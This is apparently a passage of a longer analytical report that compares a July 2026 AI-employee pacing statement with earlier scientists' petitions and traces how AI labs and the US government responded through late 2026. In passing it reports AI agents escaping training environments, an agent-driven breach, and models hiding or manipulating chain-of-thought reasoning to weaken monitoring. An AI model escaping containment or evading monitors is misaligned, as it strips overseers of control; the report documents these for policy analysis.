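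A committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a secret report on 11 June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy would not protect the American lead for long. The committee expected other countries to catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The committee believed that only international control could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust this required. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

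The Franck Report argued that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" and suggested posting inspectors at uranium mines to ration the ore, or keeping accounts of every pound mined. It added that if such control was hopeless, the United States should delay even a demonstration of the bomb, because rivals would start later if they did not know that it worked.

Truman had the final say, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson and an advisory group called the Interim Committee worked out the policy. On 1 June, ten days before the report, the committee had decided to recommend bombing Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). He left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory,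 attached a note complaining that the report left out the lives the bomb might save.

The museum considers it uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. He probably knew its argument, though, because a memo of 26 June, collected in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), summarised it for him.

Stimson also received opposing advice from Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who told him on 16 June that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In the same advice, reproduced in Famous Trials' *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), they claimed no special competence in political and military problems. An official who preferred to use the bomb could therefore reject Franck's advice and still say he had listened to the experts.

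### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, tried to bypass these officials with a petition to Truman. His first version asked the president to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago, and he then rewrote it to broaden its support, according to the notes in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first.

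Seventy people signed Szilard's final version, only 11 more than had signed the earlier one with its blunter demand. Blunt and mild petitions from the same workplace can rarely be compared, and this comparison gives a little support to Nate Soares, who wanted blunter wording in the July 2026 statement. But the two versions circulated only two weeks apart in a small laboratory, and some people may have signed one and not the other.

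The signatories included Eugene Wigner, a leading physicist, but many were junior chemists, research assistants and other staff unknown in Washington. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge in Tennessee before the military stopped the petition there, arguing that it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. At Los Alamos, where scientists were assembling the bombs, Edward Teller planned to collect signatures until Oppenheimer talked him out of it. Most of the project's workers could not have signed because Groves's secrecy rules kept them from knowing what they were making.

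A poll suggests that Szilard's colleagues were more cautious about the bomb than Stimson's advisers. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports that only 23 of about 150 votes were for using the bomb in the most militarily effective way. The most popular choice was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. That wording was vague enough for an official to read it as support for bombing a city.

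Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels, so it passed through the people with the most reason to delay it. Szilard handed it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. The military order to use the bomb went out on 25 July. Groves sent the petition to Stimson's office only in August, and an assistant filed it as secret, according to the museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

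The petition might not have changed much even if Truman had seen it. Historians disagree about how much of a decision he made. Burr reports that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice, whereas Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein agrees with Groves that Truman mostly declined to interfere with existing plans. In *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Wellerstein adds that Truman probably thought Hiroshima was a military base. If so, the petition would not have corrected him, because it never mentioned the targets.

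Truman intervened once before the attacks, by backing Stimson's wish to take Kyoto off the target list. Stimson was in the cabinet and could talk to the president, so he had more influence than 70 scientists without that access.

Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that the lists were probably used for retaliation. Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had leaked secrets, but found none. Few signatories worked on weapons after the war, either because they could not get security clearance or because they did not want to.

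The scientists had more influence once they could speak publicly. Franck's committee formed the core of the group that founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. According to *The Uncensored Franck Report* (Wellerstein, 2012), committee member Eugene Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify the report in January 1946 as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. The army agreed but removed several purely political passages. One expressed the fear that an unannounced attack would make other nations see the United States as another Germany. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission that year, though the scientists were only part of the coalition behind the law.

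### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so a dangerous gene might spread from the laboratory to people. Paul Berg of Stanford had already postponed an experiment with genes from a tumour virus after a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected. But Berg was "really shocked" to learn that other scientists were requesting materials for the same kind of experiment, according to TIME's *Doomsday*.

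Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy asked Berg for advice. He and ten colleagues published their answer in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have in nature
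- joining the DNA of animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They asked for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that no one had demonstrated the risk they were worried about, and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile research.

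Whether to pause the work was mostly up to the people who read the letter. Some protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules.

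NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976. They matched each kind of experiment to one of four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. They also set three levels of biological protection, the second of which required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress considered legislation but passed none. NIH could still enforce its rules because it paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold the money.

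Berg and his colleagues asked for a moratorium, a committee, guidelines and a meeting, and got all four within two years. These results are unusually easy to attribute to their request. NIH might have written guidelines eventually without it, but it is hard to see why biologists would have stopped their experiments in 1974 if nobody had asked them to.

The moratorium may not have been needed. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules. According to Distillations, Berg said in 1977 that the moratorium had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again. The case is good evidence that scientists can organise restraint, but it is little help in judging whether a particular alarm is justified.

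### Nuclear testing, 1957–63

By 1957 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were all testing hydrogen bombs in the atmosphere. The fallout contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones and teeth. That May, Linus Pauling, who had won a Nobel Prize for chemistry, drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop the tests. About 2,000 American scientists signed it within weeks. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a version with more than 9,000 signatures from dozens of countries.

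Few of the people who signed Pauling's appeal built weapons, so it resembled the 2023 pause letter more than the July 2026 statement. Leading weapons scientists were lobbying for continued testing. In June 1957, Lawrence and Teller told President Eisenhower in person that further tests could lead to a "clean" bomb with little fallout. Pauling had no such access and relied on publicity. In 1960, a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of people who had helped him collect signatures, and he refused to give them.

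Only the governments that had the bombs could stop the tests. They suspended testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China did not sign.

There are other strong explanations for the test ban treaty. An American nuclear test in 1954 contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which alarmed people around the world three years before Pauling's appeal. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy also hoped that a treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to the worldwide protest movement,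 which included Pauling's petition but was far larger.

The treaty left out underground tests, largely because a ban on them would have been difficult to verify. Countries could detect tests in the atmosphere from a distance, but underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

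The Nobel committee announced Pauling's Peace Prize for 1962 on the day the treaty came into force. His petition probably helped make fallout a political problem that leaders wanted to solve, but it cannot explain why they solved it in 1963 rather than 1958.

### How AI compares

| | Could the signatories stop the work? | Could one authority enforce restraint? | Did people think a rival country was close behind? |
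|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | No | Yes, the president | No, Germany had lost and the Soviet Union seemed years away |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mostly, if their colleagues joined them | Mostly, NIH in the United States | No |
| Nuclear tests, 1957 | No | Only within each country | Yes |
| AI, July 2026 | Only if far more staff joined them | Not internationally, and the US government would probably need new powers at home | Yes, China |

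The biologists had the easiest task because they were asking for a delay of months in two narrow kinds of research, and they promised to postpone their own experiments. Berg's co-signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. The July 2026 signatories promised nothing about their own work, and most of their colleagues had not signed. Even if all of them had stopped, their employers could have tried to replace them or give more of the work to AI.

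Funding matters too, because a biologist who ignored the guidelines could lose an NIH grant, while frontier AI labs get their money from investors and customers. The US government could set conditions on its contracts with the labs, but that would be a much weaker threat. AI companies also face the collective action problem described earlier.

Some of the July 2026 signatories compared AI to nuclear physics instead. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened an intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction", and Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, wrote on the *Pacing the Frontier* website that Manhattan Project scientists had feared igniting the oxygen in the atmosphere but ran their test anyway. He worried that a race with China would lead people to take similar risks. Axios also reported his comparison.

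Zhao's analogy is weaker than it seems, because the physicists had worried mainly about nitrogen and calculated before the test that it would not ignite. AI developers have no comparable calculation showing that they will keep control of a much more capable system, so his warning may be more justified than the analogy suggests.

Unlike the AI labs, which are private companies in several countries, the Manhattan Project belonged to the government, so Truman could have ordered it to stop. Szilard's petition was secret and his superiors obstructed it, whereas the July 2026 statement was public and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. The AI signatories therefore had much less trouble being heard, but their audience had less power to grant the request.

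Szilard was also asking about the use of a finished weapon, only weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the Chicago laboratory had done most of its work, so a strike there would hardly have delayed the bomb. The AI signatories wrote before the development that worried them most was complete. Part of their fear was that AI would act against its developers' wishes, which an atomic bomb could not do because it has no aims of its own.

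The Franck Report is a closer match than the petition because it called for international control and considered how to check it. Its plan to account for every pound of uranium resembles current proposals to track AI chips. But counting chips would reveal less about what already exists, because a bomb uses up its uranium, while a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes.

Ullas Gargi of Meta preferred another precedent, the international treaty that protected the ozone layer. The treaty succeeded partly because manufacturers could replace the harmful chemicals with others that did much the same job. A lab that gives up a more capable model has no obvious substitute for it.

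Of the three petitions, Pauling's addressed the problem most like AI's, since rival countries each feared falling behind and could not fully check on one another. The closest precedent for the July 2026 signatories' request is probably Project Vela, which the US government began in 1959 to develop ways of detecting nuclear tests. It funded earthquake research and satellites that could spot explosions from space. Better detection made later test bans easier to verify, but governments did not agree on a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and that treaty is still not in force.

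## Did the AI companies change course after the July 2026 statement?

The July 2026 signatories addressed the US government, but their employers responded too. By early December, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Anthropic had let outside evaluators into its offices and postponed a training run, and OpenAI had proposed limits on how capable AI may become. Both companies kept building stronger models.

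### What the statement cannot explain

Some of the companies' caution in 2026 came before the statement. OpenAI paused part of its training because of the Hugging Face breach, which it had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic had asked in June for a verifiable way to slow down, and Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had each proposed an outside body with power over releases.

Little changed in the first month after the statement. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for colleagues who needed technical help, because AI agents now provided much of it. People still chose the research priorities and had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

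OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In an interview that Axios (2026) published the same day, Sam Altman said "I don't want to go too doomer here" and that things had gone "quite well so far".

### Nine days in September

Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a much gloomier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He had signed the July statement but did not mention it in the essay.

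Pachocki was especially worried about monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. The company tries not to reward or punish anything written there, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions. But this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

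He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. But in the same essay he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He added that this was not necessarily what researchers should do collectively. His position resembles that of a lab in the two-lab model, which would prefer that everyone pace development but races while the others are racing.

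Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI over the previous three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", accused them of "gambling with our lives" and urged other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

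Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. But *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic was trying its best, so he did not fully share Coxon's view of the company. He admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

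By 11 September, Altman had told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside its rivals. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, adds that the company had already paused some development.

The next day, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which gave two reasons for his change of mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach. He feared a similar swarm of agents could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

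He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not its rivals did.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

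Within hours, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call by Anthropic's CEO to slow AI development. In *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, Murphy (2026) counted three chief executives of leading American AI companies who had publicly called for a global slowdown. Altman and Musk risked little by agreeing, because the coordinated steps would bind them only if their rivals joined in. Musk had also signed the 2023 pause letter and launched xAI less than four months later.

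### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators fairly quickly. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture. It said evaluators should be independent, which includes owning no shares in the company they evaluate.

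Anthropic gave METR's six-person team equipment and desks but kept the right to remove some sensitive findings from what the team publishes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Dave Karpf had objected to the plan a month earlier. He pointed out that Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators who earn similar pay from the people who fund the lab are not independent, and that those who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for jobs at the lab. He compared the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the company's accounting fraud. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had over it.

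More broadly, Karpf complained that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He preferred government enforcement, and cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thought the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

METR's first results from inside Anthropic, two reports published on 5 November, provide some evidence on both sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it also says those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI development, which a captured auditor would probably not have published.

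However, Anthropic made cuts to METR's other report, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. But readers have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see. And if METR had found something alarming, it could have told the public but could not have ordered Anthropic to stop. So Karpf's objection about authority still stands, though his prediction of capture has not come true so far.

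### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI spent the autumn looking for something that companies could agree to limit. In October, Altman went over three proposals the industry had discussed with employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article expressed doubt that all the frontier labs would agree on one.

On 22 November, Pachocki published perplexity scores for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that labs adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

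Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Suppose a model predicts each next word in a text. If it always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the model improves and that probability rises to 1/3, its perplexity falls to 3.

When the probability *p* varies from word to word, the formula is

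perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*).

The average inside the brackets is the pretraining loss. For example, if a model gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39, and its perplexity is again 4. Loss and perplexity always rise and fall together, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. Lower is better, so a limit would be a floor that models may not go below. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

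*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. The measure also captures improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, so a limit of 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, would have done little to slow them.

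Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

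Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The last two omissions correspond to detection and the penalty in the two-lab model.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he had three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit.

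His main objection was that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would therefore have blocked the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

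Kaplan also argued that labs could easily cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same point with the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one word in a hundred contained a Z, and a lab trained its model to give those words a probability of one in ten billion, the model's perplexity would rise from 4 to almost 5, but it would be hardly less useful. A careful inspector would catch a trick this crude, but subtler ones might be much harder to find.

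His last objection was that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Labs could also use the time to find better training methods, so that their models improve suddenly when the limit is lifted.

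Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki had already acknowledged, including that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between labs. They think a limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI development.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much a perplexity limit would miss by comparing open-weight reasoning models that had the same perplexity but were released at different times. Their scores on an index of general ability rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that they do, particularly because labs under a limit would put far more effort into everything it didn't cover.

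Besides loss, Kaplan proposed tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is closest to what worried the July signatories, but it is probably also the hardest to measure from outside.

The exchange immediately reduced the labs' secrecy about their loss figures, which they had guarded closely. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage. Two rival labs can now use real numbers to argue about a common limit, a small part of the technical groundwork the July statement requested.

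### Which promises have the companies kept?

| What the company said it would do | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 12 September: give outside evaluators employee-like access | METR's team had started by 15 October and had published two reports. |
| OpenAI, 12 September: give outside evaluators similar access | Three safety researchers whom it had dismissed were asking it on 8 October to keep this promise. |
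| OpenAI, 6 September: hold back further scaling when necessary | In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped. |
| Anthropic, 30 November: delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | The delay runs from November to January, so it had not finished. |
| Anthropic, 30 November: wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | It was too early to tell. |
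| OpenAI, 30 November: accept shared limits on capability | The labs had not agreed on a limit. |

OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but Constantin does not say how long the pause lasted. OpenAI paused because of another escape from a training environment, so it did so at least partly to fix a dangerous fault. The pause therefore does not necessarily show that the company had decided to go more slowly.

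Anthropic's six-week delay looks more like pacing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

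A delay like this is a sacrifice, so it is some evidence that the company's alarm is sincere and not advertising. It is not conclusive, because a company in the lead can wait more easily than its rivals can. The public also cannot check when Anthropic would otherwise have started, though METR's staff might be able to.

The 14-day wait is a much smaller restriction because it delays only the use of the newest model for research on making AI more capable. Staff can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If Anthropic finished a new frontier model every six weeks, its researchers would spend a third of their time one model behind. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could become longer.

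### Did development slow down?

The models themselves show no sign of a slowdown. Five days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. By the end of November, AI had also solved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and had a further model in-house. Larsen and colleagues saw "remarkable acceleration" over the past year or so in the loss figures that Pachocki published.

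Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 reported that the November model was a marked improvement on Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Counting only public releases would therefore understate how fast Anthropic was moving.

The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. It also warned that much of the evidence it had seen, but could not publish, was open to several interpretations.

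METR's estimate does not isolate what happened after 28 July, because some of the acceleration probably came earlier. It also reflects work that Anthropic did before its November delay, and the delay will affect its models only in 2027. The estimate cannot show how fast Anthropic would have moved if Amodei had never called for a slowdown.

Even if Anthropic had made no progress during the six-week delay, it would still be moving almost 1.8 times as fast over the year as in 2024 and 2025. At twice the earlier speed, the other 46 weeks would bring as much progress as 92 weeks did before. This rough calculation exaggerates the delay's effect, since Anthropic postponed only one stage of work on one model.

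In September, Amodei asked companies to improve their models more slowly, but by early December the public evidence did not show that any of them had done so. The companies did not claim to be stopping, and in his November essay Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Did staff bring about the change?

No executive appears to have credited the July statement with changing a decision. Amodei, who had signed it, came closest in September, when he linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the statement's website and gave his essay almost the same name. This shows that the statement influenced how he described the goal, but the two reasons he gave for wanting to slow down were faster progress and the breach.

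Both reasons fit the dates better than the petition does. METR published its investigation of the breach on 26 August, and Amodei drew on it to describe how the agents had behaved. Both developments also worried the signatories and could easily have led to the petition and the essay independently. Anthropic had been making a similar argument since June.

Journalists gave staff more credit for the change than executives did. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) presented Altman's new caution as following researchers' warnings, resignations and breaches. The timing partly supports this account. Altman sounded relaxed on 3 September but was discussing a slowdown with staff by 11 September, after Pachocki's essay and Coxon's resignation. The July statement alone cannot explain the change, because it was already five weeks old when he sounded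 relaxed.

Altman's tone may also have depended on his audience, in which case his position changed less than it appeared to. On the day of the statement, he said that the industry might have to pace itself, and he made his milder remarks in September just before addressing a meeting of technology ministers.

Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's essay was published. Amodei had probably begun the essay by then, since it was 3,800 words long and committed the company to a new policy, but the resignation may have affected its timing or tone.

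Commercial motives are harder to rule out. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his September essay, and it announced its training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. A company in the lead could benefit from rules that hold everyone at the same speed. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, which might have made a pause in training easier to accept. But neither motive explains why Anthropic would delay its own model while its rivals carried on, or why OpenAI would publish figures that help its competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, so a useful test is whether the companies' lobbying matches their statements.

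Amodei did describe one way that staff influence labs without petitions. He wrote in November that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This account favors Anthropic, but it is consistent with evidence from earlier disputes that labs respond to the risk of losing people they need.

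Even without the July statement, Anthropic would probably have brought in evaluators and called for a slowdown, and OpenAI would certainly have had to deal with its escaping agents. The statement more plausibly made it easier for rival companies to discuss pacing in public, since each already knew that hundreds of the others' staff supported pacing. Dated drafts of Amodei's essay, or minutes of the meetings where Anthropic decided on its delay, would be much better evidence of the statement's influence than anything the executives have said so far.

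## Did governments change course after the July 2026 statement?

The US government had changed course on frontier AI before the employees published their statement. In the previous two months, it had ordered tests of new models' hacking capabilities, forced two of Anthropic's models offline and persuaded OpenAI to delay another. After the statement, members of Congress proposed tougher measures, but most of them cited the Hugging Face breach, not the employees. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI. By early December 2026, no government appeared to have funded the pacing tools that the signatories wanted.

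### What the Trump administration had already done

For most of his second term, President Trump championed the AI industry. He repealed Joe Biden's orders on AI safety, lifted export controls on AI chips and threatened to sue states that enforced their own AI rules. In the spring of 2026, his administration began to consider formal reviews of new models before release. The Week's *AI* summarises three explanations from the journalist Tina Nguyen: Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries had started writing their own rules, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, had lost that post in March.

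Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. It told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). It also gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for sharing models. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners.

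The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing, as the law firm Taft noted in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Labs could therefore decline to take part. A lab that did take part would delay each release by at most 30 days, and it could presumably keep using the model for its own research in the meantime.

The framework's deadline fell four days after the employees' statement, but the statement cannot explain the framework, because agencies had been working on it since June in response to Mythos. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the announcement of Mythos had set off alarm in Washington. It is also hard to tell what the agencies produced. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued the administration under freedom of information law to obtain the framework, according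 to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took a much less voluntary approach and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it had concluded that their safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Anthropic took both models offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later let Mythos 5 return on a limited basis, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The White House also asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it in stages.

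These restrictions split Trump's supporters in the technology industry. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes Sacks as warning that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear rules but complained of "a moving target". Two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems already matched the best American models at hacking. Critics could therefore also argue that the restrictions held back American companies without preventing others from having the same hacking capability.

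The restrictions of June 2026 did more to hold back frontier models than anything the US government is known to have done after the statement. But they delayed only releases, so Anthropic and OpenAI could keep training new models. The signatories knew about the government's work and presented their request as a continuation of it, so the administration's change of course helped to shape the petition rather than resulting from it.

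### Two bills from the week before

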